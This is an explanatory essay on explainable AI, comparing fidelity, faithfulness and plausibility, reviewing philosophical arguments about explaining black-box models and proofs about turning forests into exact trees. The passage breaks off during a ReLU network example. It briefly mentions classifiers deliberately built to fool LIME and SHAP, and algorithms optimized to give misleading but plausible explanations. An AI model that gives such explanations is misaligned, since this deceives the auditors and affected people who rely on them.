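# Can explanations of black-box models be faithful, and can they make a model white-box?

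## What black box, white box, fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility mean

Explainable artificial intelligence is research into how to explain to people the way predictive models arrive at their outputs. A predictive model takes in facts about a case and returns a score or a category, such as the chance that a borrower will repay or the disease that best fits a scan. In most current models, a computer has fitted the rule for doing this to past records, which is called training. Many of these models do far more arithmetic than a person can follow, so researchers have written separate procedures that produce explanations of a finished model or one of its decisions. Researchers still disagree about whether these explanations can accurately describe what the model computes, and whether enough explaining can make such a model understandable to people.

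The answers matter to anyone whose loan, job application or bail hearing passes through such a model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) gives examples. A program that screened applicants for St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s discriminated against ethnic minorities and women. It made no reference to ethnicity, but surnames and places of birth revealed the same information. In a study of 500,000 American credit records, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between three large credit bureaus, a gap that can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. If the explanation for a low score is false, the borrower may spend a year fixing the wrong thing, and an auditor who relies on it may pass a model that ought to fail.

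### Why a model may be closed to us

A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that are proprietary. A proprietary function can be simple. A lender's formula might be a weighted sum of six facts, but it is a black box to applicants until the lender publishes it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, mention trade secrets, the privacy of other people, and the risk that applicants will game the system as reasons for owners to keep a model secret.

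A model can be too complex to understand even after it is published. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of many decision trees, each a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. Every test may be in plain words ("income below £20,000?"), and a reader could check any one of them, but nobody can hold a thousand trees in mind and work out how the vote will go.

Neural networks raise a further difficulty because they can be open to inspection and still unreadable. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units, and training sets the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. Some companies publish their models' weights in a file that anyone can download, often containing billions of numbers. No line of the file corresponds to a test like "income below £20,000", and a reader can learn almost nothing from a single weight on its own.

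Open weights are still useful. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that they give researchers full access to a model's internal states and output probabilities, which is enough to answer many questions about how the model works. But researchers who want to know how the training data shaped a behaviour often also need the data, or saved copies of the model from earlier in its training.

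The word "unreadable" also needs qualifying, because large language models have recently begun to interpret the weights of other networks. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) recounts an earlier report in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read small networks from their raw weights alone but relied on code and repeated evaluation to edit larger language models. *Weight Oracles* (2026) investigates language models built to read weights, and treats it as an open question whether they can produce a structured description of what a network has learned. Even if they can, the description is one network's report about another, and the person reading it still has to ask whether it is accurate.

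A white box is a model whose actual computation a suitably trained person can inspect and follow, so having the weights is not enough. Some papers use the term more loosely. *Computation, not weight access*, for example, uses "white box" for the condition in which the auditing model gets the weights and a calculator.

### How much a person has to follow

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three senses of transparency that people tend to confuse. One is simulatability: a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is imprecise, but Lipton argues that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that a decision tree can be enormous even when each prediction follows only a short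 path from top to bottom, so a person might be able to follow any one prediction without understanding the whole model.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable, however small it is. But Lipton warns against trusting the apparent meaning of the parts too readily. In a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

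Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training methods worked well even though researchers did not understand why.

Under these definitions, the models usually ranked as most transparent may not be. A linear model with ten thousand inputs is not simulatable, and Lipton allows that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Later papers still use his terms, but with somewhat different meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats them as cumulative levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's wording, because a person can work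 through a five-branch tree by hand when its inputs are labelled V1 to V5, without knowing what any of them stands for. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean an open mathematical process from input to output, which is a property of the finished model, whereas Lipton used the term for a property of its training.

Whether a model is a white box depends mostly on simulatability and decomposability. A training procedure that mathematicians fully understand can still produce a model too large for anyone to follow, such as a linear model with ten thousand inputs.

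### What explanation methods produce

Restricting a model's form before training, say to a decision tree four levels deep, can make it transparent by design, so that its own computation can serve as its explanation. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) accept that a simple model is its own best explanation. They argue that for a complex model, people need a simpler "explanation model", which they define as any interpretable approximation of the original.

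An approximation of this kind is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure explains a finished model or one of its decisions. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which cover a model's whole logic, from local ones, which cover a single decision. The standard global method is to train a surrogate model. Engineers run the black box on many cases, record its outputs, and fit a small decision tree or rule list to those outputs rather than to the real-world outcomes. The reader then studies the small model.

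LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a surrogate to the neighbourhood of one case. The procedure makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, runs the black box on each copy, and counts copies close to the original more heavily. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

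L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, L adds up the squared gaps between f and g with the closeness π of each copy as its weight, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice g is a weighted sum with a handful of terms. For a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu, the result might be a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

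Such a list is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, produces another, but also requires the model's average prediction plus all the contributions to equal the output being explained. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages those changes over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. Each input's average is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive attribution satisfies three conditions: the sum matches the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes in a way that keeps or raises that input's effect.

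A saliency map is a feature attribution for images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) calculated the derivative of a network's class score with respect to each pixel and displayed the sizes of these derivatives as a picture. Each derivative measures how strongly a tiny change in the pixel would move the score. The derivatives describe the network's behavior only for images very close to the original, and Lipton cautions that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

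Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed a decision. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. An ideal counterfactual changes the facts as little as possible, though an applicant may find several different ones more useful, since some facts are easier to change than others. Wachter and colleagues state that these explanations describe how the decision depends on outside facts without describing the algorithm's internal logic. They see this as an advantage because the model's owner can provide such an explanation without opening the black box.

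### Fidelity and faithfulness

Suppose a model flags anyone with three or more prior arrests and nobody else. An analyst who cannot see this rule has records on 1,000 people. The model flags 450 of the 500 who live in district A and 50 of the 500 who live in district B. The analyst proposes a surrogate that flags everyone in A and nobody in B. It agrees with the model on the 450 people flagged in A and the 450 not flagged in B, or 900 of the 1,000.

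Fidelity is how often an explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the model. Here it is 90%. Guidotti and colleagues compute it like accuracy, but with the black box's outputs in place of the true answers. The formula in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) amounts to the number of examples on which the explanation and the black box agree, divided by the total number of examples.

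Fidelity depends heavily on the choice of examples. In a town where the model flags 250 people in each district, the same surrogate has a fidelity of only 50%, though neither rule has changed. A fidelity score is also easier to interpret alongside the score of a trivial explanation. "Flag nobody" scores 50% on the original 1,000 people, and it would score 95% in a population where the model flags one person in twenty.

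Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes it in terms of the model's true reasoning process. The district surrogate is not faithful at all, because the model never uses the district. For example, the model and the surrogate both flag a man in district A with four prior arrests. If he moves to B and his record stays the same, the surrogate stops flagging him but the model still does.

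Higher fidelity would not make the surrogate's explanation correct. If the model had happened to flag all 500 people in A and none in B, the surrogate would match it perfectly and still be just as wrong about its rule. It is safer to infer that an explanation is unfaithful when fidelity is low. Jacovi and Goldberg find that one of the field's working assumptions is that an interpretation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Rudin, who argues more broadly that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, gives a parallel case with race in place of district. Her imagined model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, so a surrogate that uses race can copy its outputs fairly well. She sees the same confusion between a surrogate's rule and the model's in the dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American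 courts.

Methods that query the model directly can do better here. For the man with four arrests, a correct counterfactual is that the model would not have flagged him if he had two. SHAP's result depends on how contributions are defined. Lundberg and Lee define them through the expected output given what is known so far. The model flags half of all people, so the starting value is 0.5. The expected output is 0.9 if we know only that the man lives in A, and 1 if we know his arrests. If the district is added first, it contributes 0.4 and the arrests contribute 0.1. If the arrests are added first, they contribute 0.5 and the district contributes nothing. The averages are 0.2 for the district and 0.3 for the arrests, so the district gets two fifths of the credit even though the model never uses it.

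Lundberg and Lee also offer a shortcut that treats the inputs as independent. It gives the district zero and the arrests the full 0.5. In this example, the shortcut describes the model's formula more accurately, because the full definition also reflects who lives where.

Papers define these terms differently, so a reader has to check each paper's definitions before comparing numbers. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses "fidelity" for how well an explanation aligns with the model's internal workings, which is faithfulness. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) defines fidelity as the distance between the real explanation and the approximate one, but says that nobody has the real explanation for a black box, so researchers must use a proxy. Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to be "locally faithful", meaning that it matches the model's behaviour near the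 case, which is fidelity over a small region. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), fidelity means imitating the black box's decisions, while "faithfulness" names a test that removes the supposedly important features step by step and measures the effect on the model. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines fidelity by the model's predictions but lists two metrics with "faithfulness" in their names under fidelity.

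### Plausibility

Another explanation of the flags might be that the model picks out people without steady work. Many readers would find this convincing because it fits what they already believe about crime. But suppose employment is unrelated to arrests among these 1,000 people, so that half of the flagged and half of the unflagged have a steady job. The explanation then agrees with the model on 500 people, no better than "flag nobody", and the model does not use employment. The explanation has only plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how convincing an interpretation is to humans.

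It is easy to make an explanation plausible without making it faithful. Engineers can train a text generator on explanations written by people, then use it to explain a model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this does not guarantee faithfulness, because the training rewards resemblance to human explanations. Lipton had already warned that an algorithm optimized to placate its audience may present "misleading but plausible explanations". He compares this to hiring and college admissions, where talk of leadership or originality has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

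An explanation can also be accurate but look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, the words LIME weighted most heavily included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Nobody would offer these as reasons, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier very probably did rely on it. The explanation was useful because it showed the researchers that the classifier would not generalize to posts from elsewhere. A method tuned to produce explanations that readers find convincing might well have hidden this fault.

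Readers cannot test whether an explanation is faithful by judging whether it looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone able to judge faithfulness would already have to understand the model, and so would not need the explanation. They worry about a courtroom where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge cannot tell from the explanation itself, and the defence may spend its time disputing a reason that played no part in the prediction.

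## Conceptual arguments about whether a faithful explanation is possible

Rudin argues that no method can produce a faithful explanation of a black box. She defines an explanation as a separate model that should replicate most of what the black box does, and writes that such explanations "must be wrong". The argument takes her only a few sentences. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs like this:

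1. An explanation that was completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model.
2. Anyone who had that explanation could use it instead of the model, so they would not need the model. The model would have been interpretable in the first place.
3. A black box is not interpretable, so any explanation of it must differ from it somewhere.
4. An explanation is wrong wherever it differs from the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time.
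5. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box.

If this is right, better methods cannot fix the problem. But the argument depends on the word "equal," which could mean several things when applied to an explanation and a model.

### Functions, procedures and descriptions

A function pairs inputs with outputs. A procedure is a series of steps for getting from the input to the output, and different procedures can compute the same function. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one clerk might do 99 additions while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result, and both get 5,050. A description is what someone writes down about a procedure, and one procedure can have many descriptions. A programmer can hand over a program as source code with comments or as a string of ones and zeros, and the computer takes the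 same steps either way.

A toy network with a single unit decides whether to approve a loan from three yes-or-no facts: whether the applicant has a job, owns a home and has repaid a loan before. It adds 0.71 for the job, 0.69 for the home and 0.73 for the repaid loan, and approves her if the total exceeds 1.2. Any two of these weights add up to at least 1.40, and no single weight reaches 1.2, so the network approves exactly those applicants who have at least two of the three. That sentence gives the network's output for all eight possible inputs and is easier to read than the decimals. The gain in readability would be much larger if training had spread the same rule over several thousand weights.

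If "equal" means computing the same function, Rudin is right that a readable explanation equal to the model would make the black box unnecessary. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, concedes this point while defending post-hoc methods. However, this does not show that no such explanation exists. Whether one exists for a particular network has to be settled partly by mathematics, where the complexity gap theorem is one relevant result, and partly by looking for one. An explanation that computes the same function could still be unfaithful, because it could follow a different procedure from the model.

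An explanation can describe the same procedure as a model without reproducing the model's weights. "The network gives each fact nearly the same weight, and approves once the total passes a level that any two facts reach" is a true and readable account of the toy network's steps. Rudin could answer that the toy network was therefore interpretable all along. But then the claim that nobody can faithfully explain a black box becomes true by definition, since people would stop calling a model a black box as soon as someone explained it well enough. Such a model was a black box until the explanation made it a white box. Her remaining argument is a prediction that nobody will find such descriptions for the large models now in use. The prediction may be correct, but it needs evidence about those models.

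### Leaving things out

Rudin's definition covers only explanations that make predictions of their own, and many explanations do not. Suppose the toy network refuses an applicant who owns a home but has no job and no repaid loan. The explanation "You would have been approved if you had a job" is true, even though it does not equal the network, since it covers only one change to one application. Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs* that supporters of counterfactual explanations claim these explanations cannot be false, because the method gets them from the black box itself.

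Rudin also argues that explanations like these can be accurate and still leave out too much to be useful. Her example is a pair of saliency maps for one photograph of a dog. One map marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other marks the evidence for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. Both may correctly show which part of the picture the network uses, but they don't show what it does with that part or why it scores "Siberian husky" above "transverse flute". She adds that researchers who publish only the map for the correct label give readers false confidence in both the map and the network.

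So an explanation can leave out reasons and still be true, though the omission can lead to false beliefs. The refused applicant may conclude that she has to find a job, when repaying a small loan would have worked just as well. Sullivan describes a worse case. Lenders often use counterfactuals to give applicants recourse, meaning advice about what they can change to get a different decision. If gender was the biggest factor in the refusal, the advice can't mention it, because applicants can't act on it. The advice may all be true, but the applicant will never learn from it that the model discriminated against her. Sullivan thinks that leaving out the main reason is legitimate only if the lender makes clear that it is giving advice, not explaining the decision.

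### What 90% agreement tells us

Inferring from 90% agreement that a surrogate's explanations are "wrong 10% of the time" overstates the problem of disagreements, which are easy to catch, and understates how many explanations could be wrong. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's model on 900 of 1,000 applications. Anyone who can run both can find the 100 disagreements and withhold the explanation in those cases. The 900 agreements are harder to assess. If the surrogate's rule is as wrong as the district rule was, all 1,000 explanations are wrong, so the share of correct ones could be anything from zero to 90%.

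The final step of the argument does not follow, because a reason to distrust the explanations is not by itself a reason to distrust the model. If an interpreter mistranslates a doctor, the patient has learned nothing about the doctor's skill. Similarly, a bad explanation does not change a model's good record. Rudin argues more convincingly that engineers who add an unreliable explanation to a black box have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

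Rudin wants researchers to call approximations of a black box "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of "explanations". This seems right for surrogates fitted to past records. "The model mostly flags people who live in district A" can be a true summary even if the model does not use district as an input. The new names fit less well when a method changes an input and checks whether the output changes. If an analyst changes a man's address from district A to district B and the model still flags him, she has learned by experiment that this decision did not depend on his living in A rather than B, which trends in past predictions could not have shown.

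### Explanations as idealizations

Several philosophers have defended post-hoc methods on the grounds that many good scientific explanations are also, strictly speaking, false. Fleisher argues against what he calls the rationalization objection, which he finds in Rudin and in a 2021 paper by Babic and colleagues, who call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold". As he states it, the objection is that an explanation model does not compute the same function as the black box or perfectly reproduce its outputs, so it probably cannot give people much understanding. He accepts that explanation models have both faults but denies that they therefore give little understanding.

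The two faults are the same if "function" is meant in the mathematical sense, because different functions must give different outputs for at least one input. Elsewhere Fleisher says that the explanation model uses a different algorithm, which is a separate and more serious fault.

Fleisher's main comparison is with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they never interacted. The van der Waals equation allows for their interactions and is accurate in more conditions, yet students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases. Fleisher also describes a more extreme case, in which biologists explain how vampire bats could evolve to feed regurgitated blood to bats that failed to find a meal. Their model treats the exchanges as a repeated game between two players and assumes an infinite population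 that reproduces asexually. In a more realistic model, it would be hard to pick out the pattern biologists want to see, that bats that return favours do better in the long run.

Philosophers of science call deliberate distortions in a scientific model idealizations. Fleisher thinks LIME makes similar ones, since it treats a network as if it computed a weighted sum and sets the influence of minor features to exactly zero. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An engineer who sees this has learned something true about the classifier, even though the classifier does not compute a weighted sum.

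This argument is a good answer to the claim that an inaccurate explanation can never produce understanding, but it does not show that any particular LIME explanation does. Fleisher admits that it is trivial to create a simple and obviously false model, and he counts simplicity in an explanation's favour only if the explanation also predicts well. Rudin's side can also point out that physicists know when the gas law breaks down, while someone reading a LIME chart usually doesn't know when the chart does. They can add that physicists cannot choose how gases behave, while a bank can choose a transparent model, without losing accuracy if Rudin is right about that. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, replies that this choice no longer exists in many domains, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. That is a fair reply for systems that work with free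 text, but not for a credit score based on a dozen numbers.

### Telling idealization from deception

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is not the problem, and tries to identify which falsehoods are harmless. Her example of a harmful one comes from a model that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021 to measure nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. RIVM later dropped this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. The distance that road pollution travels makes a large difference to who is responsible for the pollution. The gas law also misdescribes its subject, but the interactions it ignores barely affect the result in a gas at low pressure and high temperature.

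Sullivan takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens the principle that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. She proposes several ways to turn this into a test for explanations. Let b be the black box and e the explanation. Her "map" rule requires that

b(x) = e(x) for every input x

which is perfect fidelity. Her "elimination" rule concerns the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If X is the full set of input features and Y is any group of these supposedly irrelevant ones, then removing Y should leave the decision unchanged:

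b(X − Y) = b(X)

A third rule, "prob", relaxes either of these by requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold.

The district surrogate would pass the map rule in a town where everyone in A had three or more arrests and nobody in B did. It would still fail elimination because it treats arrests as irrelevant, yet the model stops flagging a man if we reduce his arrests from four to zero. Elimination therefore detects an error that fidelity misses. But it doesn't specify what "removing" a feature means, and whoever runs the test has to decide, because the model needs some number in the arrests column. An explanation that lists every feature as relevant would also pass automatically, which is why Sullivan, like Strevens, wants the smallest set of features that still produces the decision.

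By these standards, she finds that LIME and SHAP often fail. She cites a 2019 comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box and LIME often did worse. Her evidence on elimination is less direct. She knew of no experiment that tested it and relied partly on work by Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP missed the most important feature. This work shows that someone can deliberately fool the methods, but not how often they fail on ordinary models.

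She suggests that engineers might do better to combine several methods, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. For instance, an attack that Slack and colleagues designed for LIME did not work on SHAP. But nobody has a rule for deciding between methods that disagree. Sullivan also doubts that combining methods would suit ordinary users, who may find several explanations confusing.

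Her conclusions largely support Rudin's position in practice, since they imply that leading methods may well distort things that matter. But they leave open that a better method could avoid this.

### Understanding without a true explanation

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, goes further and gives up on explanation in the traditional sense. Philosophers of science have usually held that everything in an explanation must be true. Páez thinks black boxes make this impossible, and that researchers should instead aim for understanding, which is possible even when it relies on some falsehoods. A subway map shows the wrong distances and puts the tunnels in the wrong places, but these inaccuracies help passengers understand the network. The map still has to show the right lines, stations and intersections. Similarly, an engineer can use Newton's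 physics, which is false, to understand why a bridge collapsed.

Páez requires an explanation to do more than satisfy its audience. A surrogate must be as faithful to the original model as possible and completely open about its limits, and its intended users must be able to understand it. He is also much less impressed than Fleisher by LIME and saliency maps. These methods show how outputs vary with inputs, and he thinks that settling for this means trusting the black box like an oracle. In his view, understanding a decision requires some grasp of how the model's parts work together.

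Páez's claim that a true explanation is impossible seems too strong. He points to the millions of interdependent values inside a network and to the randomness in its training. But once training has finished, anyone with the weights can usually record every multiplication that led to a given output. That record is true and complete but useless to a human reader. The difficulty is finding a description that is both true and readable, and he does not show that this is impossible.

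Rudin's side can also argue that people want more from an explanation than understanding. A woman refused a loan by a bank is entitled to the actual reason. Fleisher agrees, writing that if a bank tells an applicant her income was too low, that must be what drove the decision, or the bank has failed to respect her right to an explanation. An idealization that is accurate enough to help an engineer find bugs may not be enough for her.

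### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation, which they call a "unicorn". They argue that every explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and, by the pigeonhole principle, must depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. Under this principle, if there are fewer possible explanations than possible reasoning processes, at least two processes must share an explanation.

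But the shared explanation could be true of both models. For example, "This model uses arrests and ignores the district" is true of a model that flags people with three arrests and of one that flags people with five. The principle shows that short explanations are incomplete, a weaker conclusion than Jacovi and Goldberg draw from it.

They agree with Rudin that explanations go wrong somewhere, but disagree with her about what to do next. They found that researchers kept looking for single counterexamples to show that a method was unfaithful, and they thought this unproductive because a counterexample could always be found. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, but not for one that answers questions.

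An average score is little comfort to someone facing a single decision, as Rudin would point out. A score for a region of inputs is more useful, because a bank might use it to decide which applicants it can give explanations to. Jacovi and Goldberg left the task of defining both scales to other researchers. Anyone who takes it up will have to avoid assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many existing tests. The clerks who both got 5,050 are a counterexample. A test based on this assumption would penalize a method for correctly giving different accounts of how the two clerks worked.

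Jacovi and Goldberg also apply their standard to the models Rudin prefers, treating the claim that a model is inherently interpretable as one to test like any other. Some researchers had made this claim about attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to the words in a text, but later studies cast doubt on whether those weights faithfully explain the output.

### Whether we need explanations at all

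Like the critics, the philosopher Juan Manuel Durán holds that current methods do not produce genuine explanations, according to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024). But he is a reliabilist, meaning he thinks a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can say how the process works. On this view, a doctor may believe a model's diagnosis because the model has an excellent record. Sullivan counts Durán among several authors who argue that explanation methods are unnecessary and that people should evaluate a model's reliability instead.

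Páez replies that a model's record of accuracy covers only the past. If the population changes, patterns that held in the old data may stop holding, and people who know only the model's accuracy cannot anticipate this. He adds that when a model makes a harmful and unexpected decision, its earlier accuracy does not help determine who is to blame.

Rudin's discussion of COMPAS, the American risk score, suggests another reply. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to account for that themselves, and she suspects that many do not know this. A judge who knows only that a score is reliable cannot tell which factors it already includes. The score also depends on more than 130 answers. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error. A reliability figure from clean data is weak evidence of how reliable those defendants' scores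 are, and they will find it hard to tell whether an error affected their score unless they can follow the calculation.

These replies show that courts and hospitals need to know more about a model than its accuracy, though the replies do not refute reliabilism about ordinary predictions.

According to Fleisher, the philosopher Maya Krishnan sees the lack of agreement about words like "interpretable" and "transparent" as a reason to doubt that the research is useful. He answers by defining these words in terms of understanding. For example, a model is interpretable to a person if that person can understand it well enough. This gives researchers a shared vocabulary, but they can still disagree about how much understanding is enough. Rudin admits that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, and thinks each field can decide what counts as interpretable. For a credit score, that might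 mean a rule short enough to check by hand. A definition that narrow avoids the confusion over terms, but researchers would still need to show that interpretability in that sense is worth having.

### From the model to the world

Rudin specifies that an "explanation" is an account of how a model works, not how the world works. Scientists often want both. For example, they train a network to predict a disease, use SHAP or a saliency map to find which features it relies on, and hope to learn something about the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference would fail even if the model and the explanation were both perfect.

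They write the inference as a chain:

f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the real phenomenon, h* is the model that scientists have trained to approximate it, and g* is the explanation, which approximates the model. The scientist wants to know about the structure of the phenomenon, such as which things cause which. Oh and Jin argue that we don't examine this structure when we check the model's reliability or the explanation's faithfulness. We check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model.

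They work through three cases, each closer to perfection than the one before. In a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, networks learned to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, which label the left or right side of the body. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers were useful only because the positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps had been faithful throughout, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy patches in the lungs. The researchers needed some knowledge of X-rays to see that the markers were not a sign of disease.

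That fault became apparent because the markers stopped working elsewhere. Suppose instead that sick patients lie on the table differently from healthy ones in every hospital that anyone can test. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on the lungs will then make identical predictions on all the available data, so comparing predictions with outcomes cannot distinguish them. A single sick patient lying as a healthy person does would distinguish them, but by assumption no such patient appears. Researchers would have to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that puts everyone in the same position. Either way, they need knowledge of the disease or of hospital practice that they did not get from the model.

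In the last case, the model matches the phenomenon on every possible input and uses no misleading features. Two models could both do this even if only one works the way the phenomenon does, and each could have a perfectly faithful explanation. With equally good evidence, a scientist using the first model would come to believe something true about the world, and a scientist using the second would believe something false. Oh and Jin conclude that the first scientist is lucky and does not have knowledge. Their argument applies the earlier distinction between function and procedure to nature. If the two scientists compared their explanations, they would see that at least one of them was wrong about the phenomenon. But even if the explanations agreed, both models might share a procedure that nature does not use.

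This argument rejects only part of Durán's reliabilism. Oh and Jin agree that a good track record is enough to justify believing a prediction, and deny only that it justifies a claim about mechanism.

Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation can describe the world correctly when the model's structure follows known causes. But restricting scientists to such models would not let them discover that structure through explanation, because they put it in when they designed the model. The model can also still work differently from the phenomenon in any finer detail that the design leaves open.

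Oh and Jin's argument also covers explanations that trace the individual circuits inside a network, because however precise these become, they still describe only the network. Such an explanation is enough for a hospital that wants to know whether its network relies on the markers or the lungs. A scientist studying the infection can treat the features the network relies on as possible clues, but has to test them on patients.

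## What can be proved about simplifying a model

Researchers have proved that every random forest, and every neural network of the most common simple kind, has an equivalent decision tree. The tree gives the same output as the original model on every possible input, so its fidelity is 100% whichever examples we test it on. Whether people can read the tree depends mostly on its size.

### Turning a forest into a single tree

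*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to replace a random forest with the smallest single tree that always gives the same answer. Each tree in the forest compares one input at a time with a threshold, such as "age above 40". Together, the thresholds from all the trees divide the possible inputs into boxes, or cells. Two people in the same cell are on the same side of every threshold, so each tree, and therefore the forest, gives them the same answer. A forest whose only thresholds are three for age and four for income has 4 × 5 = 20 cells, and running it once in each cell gives its output for every possible input.

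The algorithm then looks for the best tree for each rectangular block of neighbouring cells. If the forest gives the same answer throughout the block, one leaf is enough. Otherwise the algorithm tries every threshold that cuts the block in two, finds the shallowest tree for each half in the same way, and keeps the best cut. The depth Φ of the shallowest tree for a block B is then

Φ(B) = 1 + min over cuts of max(Φ(one half), Φ(other half))

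The 20 cells in the example form only 150 blocks, and the computer can store the answer for each. But each added input multiplies the number of cells, and ten inputs with nine thresholds each give ten billion cells. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows manageably with the problem's size. Even checking that a proposed tree matches the forest everywhere is NP-hard.

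The method was tested on six datasets, using small forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. In three datasets, the smallest exact tree had fewer leaves than the forest, and in the other three it had roughly three to fifteen times as many. On COMPAS records, the forest had 47 leaves in total on average, and the exact tree with the fewest leaves had 37. On breast cancer data, the forest had 61 leaves and the exact tree needed 890. Minimising the tree's depth instead, so that no patient had to go through more tests than necessary, increased this to 2,279 leaves.

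A reader with enough patience could work through a tree with 37 leaves. The tree takes no votes, so its procedure differs from the forest's, but a court that replaced the forest with the tree would have a white box and lose no accuracy. The breast cancer tree is no easier to grasp than the forest it came from, although a doctor could still follow the dozen or so tests that apply to one patient. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, also warns that such a tree can grow too large to interpret.

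Vidal and colleagues can make the trees much smaller by giving up exactness. Many branches cover combinations of inputs that never occur in the training data, either because they are impossible, such as a pregnant man, or because the data are sparse. Removing these branches cut the breast cancer tree from 2,279 leaves to 36, and its accuracy on new patients fell only from 95.3% to 94.6%. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every patient in the training data, but it may disagree on a new patient whose combination of test results does not appear there.

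### Unfolding a neural network

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, passes the total on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two such units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
output = 2h₁ − h₂

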